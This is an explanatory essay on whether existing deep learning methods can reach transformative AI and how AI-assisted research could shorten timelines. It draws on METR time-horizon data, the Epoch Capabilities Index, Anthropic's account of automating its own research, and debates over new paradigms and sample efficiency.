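# Reaching transformative AI with existing deep learning methods, and how self-improvement changes the timeline

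## What does it mean to reach transformative AI without a new paradigm?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of when it might arrive assume a *prosaic route*, in which developers keep scaling and refining existing deep learning methods (large neural networks, more computing power, more data, reinforcement learning) and never need a new theory of intelligence. Sceptics think today's systems lack something basic, and that transformative AI will require a discovery comparable to deep learning.

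The disagreement is mostly about timing. If existing methods are enough, the arrival date depends on inputs people can count and roughly project, such as chips, money, data and research effort. It also depends on how much AI systems speed up the research that improves them. If existing methods fall short, the date depends on a discovery, and nobody has a good way to predict when that will happen.

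### How developers train a model

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training one is like fitting a straight line to points on a graph, but on a much larger scale. The line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and a textbook formula gives the pair with the smallest error. Large language models have billions of parameters and no formula gives the best values, so developers search for good ones step by step. Training starts with random values. At each step, developers feed in examples and measure the error in the network's output, called the loss. They then work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and nudge every parameter in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

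In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in passages of text. Nobody needs to label anything by hand, because the text contains the answers. Predicting well across a large share of what people have written takes grammar, facts, programming conventions and a fair amount of reasoning, and the network learns these in the process. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably do what a user asks.

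The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to a success more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, where the program can run tests or compare the result with a known answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, such as in choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.) An earlier variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turned text predictors into chatbots in 2022 by using people's judgements of answers instead of an automatic check.

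The last ingredient is inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. Using more of it doesn't change the model's parameters. Since 2024, leading models have written out intermediate steps before they answer, trying approaches and correcting mistakes as they go. They can take more steps on harder questions, so developers can get better answers by using more inference compute.

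### What "prosaic" does and doesn't claim

Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI with human intentions, introduced the term "prosaic AI alignment" in 2016. He considered the possibility that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, using known techniques and without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought nobody would know how to make such a system do what people want, and argued that researchers could start on the problem at once because the basic design was already known.

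Christiano put the chance that AGI would come this way at more than 10%, which fell short of predicting it. One reason for the estimate was that learning algorithms with lots of computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding how to think. Ten years later, the strongest systems are still neural networks, with reinforcement learning on top much as Christiano expected, so a far higher figure now looks reasonable.

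The prosaic route leaves room for many more inventions within deep learning, although people often take "prosaic" to mean only running a current design with more computing power. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changes the training method as well as the scale, and it belongs to the prosaic route as much as bigger pretraining runs do. RLHF and long reasoning chains were also inventions. Even the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, a year after Christiano's posts. It still counts as prosaic because it is a neural network that developers train by lowering a loss.

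The line between refining existing methods and inventing a new paradigm is partly a matter of taste. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the history of the field as a family tree and asks how distant a common ancestor AGI and language models will share. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, a position near the edge of the prosaic view. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which falls outside the prosaic view.

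The essay's main argument is that even if AGI requires a new paradigm, we can't safely assume it is far off. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating how long things last. In one common form, a situation that has lasted *a* years will last at least *t* more with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is another nine years. There is a 25% chance that it comes within three, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance of an advance within about five.

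Those numbers rest on one gap each, the rule contains no information about the research, and anyone who picks different landmarks gets different dates.

The logical point doesn't depend on them, though. Someone who argues that AI requires a new paradigm still needs a separate argument that the paradigm is far away.

### Milestones

Transformative AI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, so a system could be one without being the other. A system that did only scientific research might transform the economy while failing at much of what people do. Laws and slow adoption might also keep an AGI from changing very much for years.

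Forecasters draw the AGI line in different places, and the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, has largely dropped the word. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) the team forecasts narrower milestones:

- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** can automate all of AI research and development. A practical test is whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers.
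- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. In the team's concrete version, such a system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

A SAR could arrive well before a TED-AI, since a superb AI researcher may still be a mediocre lawyer.

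Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so those dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The forecasts are outdated after three years of fast progress, but the gap between them is still a good reason not to compare one person's SAR date with another's date for transformative AI and conclude that the first person is more optimistic.

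### Inputs and effective compute

Progress along the prosaic route depends on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, data and researchers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when that compute halves. Researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by finding better methods. They need experiment compute to test their ideas, and they increasingly use inference compute to run AI models as assistants.

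Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency by this measure doubled about every nine months. If a developer in 2026 also uses 100 times the training compute of a 2019 run, effective compute grows by a factor of 100 × 700 = 70,000. With 2019 methods, the developer would need 70,000 times the original operations to do as well.

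The product is convenient but leaves out a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a fuller account would cover useful capabilities as well as loss, and allow for efficiency gains that differ with scale. The product also has no separate factor for data, and the AI Futures team assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. There is also a circularity, because efficiency means the compute needed to reach *a given capability*, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding how to measure capability.

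### Time horizon

METR's answer is to measure models in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks run to 30 hours. Skilled professionals worked through most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length, t. Researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to the results:

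chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with 50% at zero, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The trend was a doubling about every seven months, but METR (2026) later estimated a doubling every 131 days after 2023.

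A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. The success rate is an average, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so anyone who needs more reliability can expect it only on shorter tasks.

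The estimates are also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In the same note, METR put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. How long a task takes also depends on background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so a "two-hour task" means one that takes a newcomer two hours.

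Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The most serious gap concerns work that no program can mark.

 

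METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, and developers train their models heavily on tasks of that kind, so the results can overstate the models' abilities. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear feedback or changing conditions, but improved about as fast on them as on clean ones. By May 2026 the task suite had also run short of hard tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

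### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A different yardstick starts from the many benchmarks that already exist. Any single benchmark is informative for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined benchmarks together through the models they share. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, then B's results link A to C. The formula resembles METR's:

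score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The team estimated all of these together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The estimates don't use human working time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the results on a single scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between those two models amount to about four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones (described in the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

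A single index score can't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images, so two models with equal index scores may differ a lot in how much they can help with AI research. A highly specialised model can score low overall while excelling in its own field. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates their index scores. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain because few models have done well on them yet.

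### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. The idea extends a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, and Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s, but authors define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would cover almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. To avoid this ambiguity, they study *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas many other writers mean only a very rapid rise. The distinctions matter because full automation doesn't guarantee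 acceleration. AI could do all of its own research and progress could still slow down, if new ideas became harder to find faster than the AI became better at finding them.

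## How could existing methods lead from today's models to automated research?

To do all of its own research, an AI system would have to write code, run experiments, keep a project going for weeks, decide what is worth trying, and train its own replacement, all of which people at AI companies do now. On the prosaic view, developers can hand over these jobs in roughly that order, because each requires more judgment than the last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, compares this order to a career. A new engineer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

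Much of the public evidence on the early steps comes from that account. Anthropic sells these models, and Claude did some of the grading. The figures stop in May 2026, so newer models have probably exceeded some of them.

### Writing code and running experiments

The first step relies mostly on reinforcement learning. A developer builds an environment, which is a practice workspace containing a task, the tools to attempt it and a program that checks the result. Software suits this well because many projects already have bug reports and tests. The benchmark SWE-bench has the same structure. A model gets a real codebase and bug report, and its fix has to pass the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years.

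Inside the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Many staff thought its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though they don't all agree. Claude's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the work, since people still chose what to build and checked the results.

Running experiments relies more on long reasoning and on tools. A model changes something, runs it, reads the result and decides what to change next, and it can repeat this process far more often in an afternoon than a person could. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, reached about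 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so we should not expect the same gain in real training runs. The comparison with a person working on the same code is more informative. Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

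In all of these tests, though, someone else had already fixed the goal and the score.

### Keeping a longer project going

Long projects are hard partly because errors pile up. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and the worker never repairs a mistake, a hundred-step project succeeds 37% of the time and a thousand-step project almost never does. Longer work therefore depends on noticing errors and recovering from them. Kwa and colleagues saw this ability improve when they reviewed failed attempts in their time-horizon study. In 12 of its 31 failures, a GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, an early reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too soon in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although the tasks o1 failed were harder.

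The other obstacle is that a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Developers work around this with memory tools, which let a model save plans and results to files and read them later. They also use teams of agents, in which one model splits up a job and others work on the parts in parallel. Neither method changes the network, so saved notes are weaker than continual learning, in which the model itself would keep improving from experience.

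In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

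People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Even so, the agents did much more than follow instructions, because they designed every experiment themselves.

### The time-horizon trend in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a single measure of progress on longer work. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts at their tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. They estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). If the trend continued, they expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

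That now looks slow. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The bigger change came from new models. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative.

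*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings beyond a working week, so at that pace models would reach month-long tasks around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original projection.

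Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person, because timing an expert on a week-long task takes a week per attempt. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and counting the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

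A bigger doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extended METR's trend using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes of real work) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

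The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible as stated, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. But even if such problems had inflated the gap tenfold, the benchmark figures would still be more than three times too long for this kind of work. It seems reasonable to use METR's chart to judge the direction and rough speed of progress, but not to judge how long a job a company can safely hand over today.

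### Choosing what to work on

No existing technique trains models to choose research directions as well as reinforcement learning trains them to write code. A research direction may take months to show results, and nobody can rerun those months to see what the alternative would have produced. Developers can train models on substitutes, such as expert ratings of proposals or records of past projects whose outcomes are known. But a model trained on ratings may just learn what raters like.

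Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments in real sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour. Its researchers showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the person's choice. Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026.

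The person had chosen badly at these moments, so the test favoured the models. At another 127 moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is encouraging for the route through existing methods, but the second result shows that the models are still a long way from replacing a good researcher.

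METR's results support the same conclusion. Models failed to produce a useful evaluation design and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can presumably be true, because a design can narrowly pass and still not be useful.

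Anthropic argues that research taste matters less than people think, because big ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This is plausible for a company refining a method that already works. But it also implies that people would still set the direction of research, so research would not be fully automated.

### Training a successor

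The last step combines all the others, at a scale where mistakes are expensive. The system would have to choose training data, build reinforcement learning environments, divide up a large computing budget and diagnose failures during a run. It would also need evaluations good enough to tell whether the new model was actually better. Otherwise, it could spend a large amount of money improving a score that barely reflects the model's abilities.

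The weak-supervision project shows another difficulty. Agents can run hundreds of experiments on small models with little computing power, but what works on a small model may fail on a large one. Checking whether it does takes a lot of computing power, no matter how many agents there are.

Nobody has publicly shown a system doing this whole job for a leading model. Anthropic's own timeline gives the date when models build and train their successors as "20XX?". But partial automation may already matter a great deal. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The last step doesn't obviously require a new paradigm, but it is uncertain whether the training that improved coding will keep improving judgement.

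### Why AI research could come before most other work

Machines may be able to do AI research before they can do some apparently easier jobs, because a lot of AI research gives quick feedback. Tests show whether a program works, and a small training run can show within hours whether a change lowered the loss. A drug researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

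AI research also happens almost entirely on computers, so a model can read and change the code, start a run and inspect the results without a robot or a laboratory. AI companies want to automate this work more than almost any other, because any improvement helps them build the next model. Their own staff use the tools, so they see failures immediately and can turn them into new training tasks.

These advantages are strongest for the parts of the job that models already do well. In AI research too, it takes a long time to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and the largest training runs take months. So the argument gives good reason to expect most of AI research to be automated early, but much less reason to expect the rest to be automated quickly.

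### Proposed alternatives to large language models

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, surveys researchers who think this route will fail. Most of them accept that larger language models will keep improving for a while, but they doubt this will lead to general intelligence, and they disagree about what is missing.

**World models.** Yann LeCun thinks AI needs an internal model of how the world works, so that it can predict what an action will do before taking it. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary rather than raw text or pixels, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. A robot running one version learned to follow commands to move particular objects it hadn't seen before. LeCun's company, AMI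 Labs, and computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, which builds models that generate interactive scenes, have each raised over $1 billion.

Language models may already form some kind of world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Other researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but found that their internal map was full of impossible routes. Accurate predictions evidently don't guarantee an accurate world model. The rival world-model systems are also at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's versions to GPT-2.

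**Pure reinforcement learning.** David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human writing. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. The precedent for his approach is AlphaZero, which his team built in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Current language models also use reinforcement learning, but mainly to refine what they have already learned from text. Relying on it more heavily is difficult because most real-world tasks don't have clear rules and a winner, as chess does.

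**Neurosymbolic systems.** Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, thinks language models can recombine what they know but can't produce truly new concepts. He wants to join them to a symbolic system that would work on and revise an explicit network of concepts. The company's main early demonstration was a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When two of Transformer's staff gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary.

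Some people who have benefited from scaling also have doubts about whether existing methods are enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has returned to an "age of research". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

These objections don't all apply equally to automated AI research. A system can be very bad at driving or folding laundry and still find a better training method, so a poor grasp of the physical world may delay AGI without much delaying a Superhuman AI Researcher. Cao's objection is more serious because research needs new ideas. But Claude agents have already proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem, so the objection has to be about a deeper kind of novelty, and it is hard to say in advance what would count.

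### How long would a new paradigm take?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that even if the sceptics are right that something is missing, it may arrive soon. Part of his argument is the Lindy calculation, which gives a 25% chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years. He accepts that ideas may get harder to find, but thinks growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this out, and that AI will add to their number. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because of scaling up, but companies now have the computers already, so the next advance could be put to use faster. If language models stopped improving, Alexander would expect a few months of confusion while companies tried out proposals they already had.

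A new paradigm can reuse existing computers, but it may need new data. World models need video of people doing ordinary things, preferably filmed from their own point of view, and far less of that exists than text. Companies are paying people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry. A few months looks optimistic for an approach whose training data still has to be collected.

Alexander also thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. This seems wrong, since Google DeepMind has been building world models and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Correcting the mistake strengthens Alexander's conclusion, because work that has already started should shorten the wait for a new paradigm.

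The Lindy figures are the weakest part of the argument. Alexander counts from the last big success, nine years ago, but a sceptic could count from when people began looking for the missing piece. LeCun, for example, has spent decades on brain-inspired designs. If the count starts thirty years ago, the same rule gives a 25% chance of success within ten years, whereas Alexander's count gives that chance within three. The estimate also depends on how many ideas are missing. Alexander's count gives a 40% chance of one transformer-sized advance within six years. If AGI needs two, one after the other, and each wait follows the same rule independently, the chance of getting both in that time is about 11%.

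This matters more to people who are surer that an idea is missing. If we take Hassabis's even odds and assume for simplicity that at most one idea is missing, the chance that nothing is missing, or that the idea is found within three years, is 50% plus half of 25%, or about 63%. The thirty-year clock lowers that only to about 55%. For a sceptic who gives existing methods a 5% chance of being enough, the two clocks give about 29% and 14%. Even 14% is too high for the sceptic to dismiss, but neither figure includes the time needed to scale up the new idea.

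## Can models learn enough from the data there is?

Many people who expect a new paradigm point to how slowly today's models learn. Learning efficiency, which most researchers call sample efficiency, is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. A model that learns less from each example needs more examples, so it may run out of data before it has learned enough.

Suppose a person can learn a trade from 100 worked cases and a model needs 1,000 times as many, or 100,000. If a million records of that trade exist, the model can learn it, and the developer only has to use more computing power. If only 5,000 exist, the model can't learn the trade from records, however many chips the developer owns.

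### Words and tokens

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, compared people with models in a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

which Patel rounds to 200 million. Models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference is too small to matter here. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists training sets of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These models read between 75,000 and 200,000 times as much as a person does. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would take a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. The largest closed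 models may have one, but none of the open models on that list comes close.

### Why people dispute the comparison

One reply is that evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so training a network from random values may be more like repeating evolution than raising a child. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about three billion letters, only 1–2% of which code for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome could still hold a good design for a learning system, including what the system finds rewarding. If that is what evolution supplied, the reply supports Patel's case, because the brain would then have a better way of learning that AI developers haven't found.

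Another reply is that children learn from much more than words. The LessWrong essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a 40-trillion-token training set contains. But Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes both point out that people born blind get none of this visual information and still grow up with normal general intelligence. Children also choose what to look at and ask about, which in theory could explain the whole gap, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* finds that what they choose doesn't look especially informative.

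A stronger reply is that models learn far more than any one person does. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law, pharmacology and thousands of software libraries. Nobody learns all of that from 200 million words, so part of the data gap exists because the model learns more. A fairer test would measure how much additional data a model needs to learn one new skill after its general training.

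The answer depends on whether the learning has to last beyond a session. Within a session, a model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Training a skill into the model's parameters takes far more data. Patel describes a process in which hundreds of experts write sample answers, scoring guides and explanations for each skill, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. By comparison, a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

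People also rely heavily on what they already know. In a 2018 experiment described in the LessWrong essay, Dubey and colleagues disguised the familiar objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise a ladder or a key. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, and outside guesses put the largest models at 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps size explains the gap. A formula from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a way to check:

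loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can get below. The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The study's estimates were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

When a developer divides computing power optimally between N and D, the parameter penalty is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data penalty. An infinitely large model would have no parameter penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty 1.82 times as large. This reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that increasing model size can't close the gap.

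That calculation understates how much data a larger model could save, because developers train smaller models for longer than it assumes, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this overtraining at up to 100 times the optimal amount. For a model overtrained that much, the same formula implies that increasing its size could cut the data needed by a factor of about 140. Even then, a 75,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 500-fold, and the formula may not hold so far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

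Deep learning can need much less data when developers design for it. EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. On another, a detective game that gives few rewards, it scored 100, while people score about 70,000. The LessWrong essay predicts that methods like this will close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation on each example. That solution would still rely on existing deep learning methods, but nobody has shown that it works across the range of tasks language models perform.

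### Learning on the job

The more practical objection is that language models stop learning once they are released. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that people are useful mainly because they improve with practice, as they build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to clean up transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated their work five out of ten. The human editors had also started out imperfect, but they learned what the audience liked.

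Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practiced. No instructions would be good enough. Reinforcement learning can change the model itself, but someone has to build a practice environment for each part of the job, whereas human editors learned the job without one.

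Patel thought that without continual learning, existing models would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even if companies collected more data. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces his later argument that if models will soon learn on the job, companies are wasting money teaching them to use web browsers and Excel in advance, and if they won't, AGI isn't close.

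There are several replies.

**Learning within the context window.** Models improve during a session. Patel found that after he rewrote a few of a model's bad paragraphs, its next suggestions were good. The improvement disappears when the session ends.

Memory files work well for facts and decisions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel saw a coding model undo a hard-won improvement because the summary of its earlier work left out why it had been made.

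**Frequent retraining.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within a few months of each other in 2026, so a model's weights don't stay fixed for long. A developer could train each version on lessons from the last, but many customers won't share those lessons.

Patel himself stressed that copies of a model could pool what they learn. If a model learns 1,000 times more slowly than a person, 100,000 copies could together gain the equivalent of 100 days of human experience every day. Pooling helps most with skills that many workplaces share, and much less with learning which clips suit one particular podcast, because only a few copies would work on that podcast.

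Together these replies apply to much ordinary work. They are weakest for jobs that depend on months of unwritten local knowledge, as many senior jobs do.

### How Patel's view changed

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, and he now thinks AI could match the best human researchers within a couple of years.

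In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. Although he hasn't concluded that models have learned to learn, he now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as generally as people do. This is a way out of his dilemma, because teaching models skills in advance isn't a waste if one of those skills is the research that makes such teaching unnecessary.

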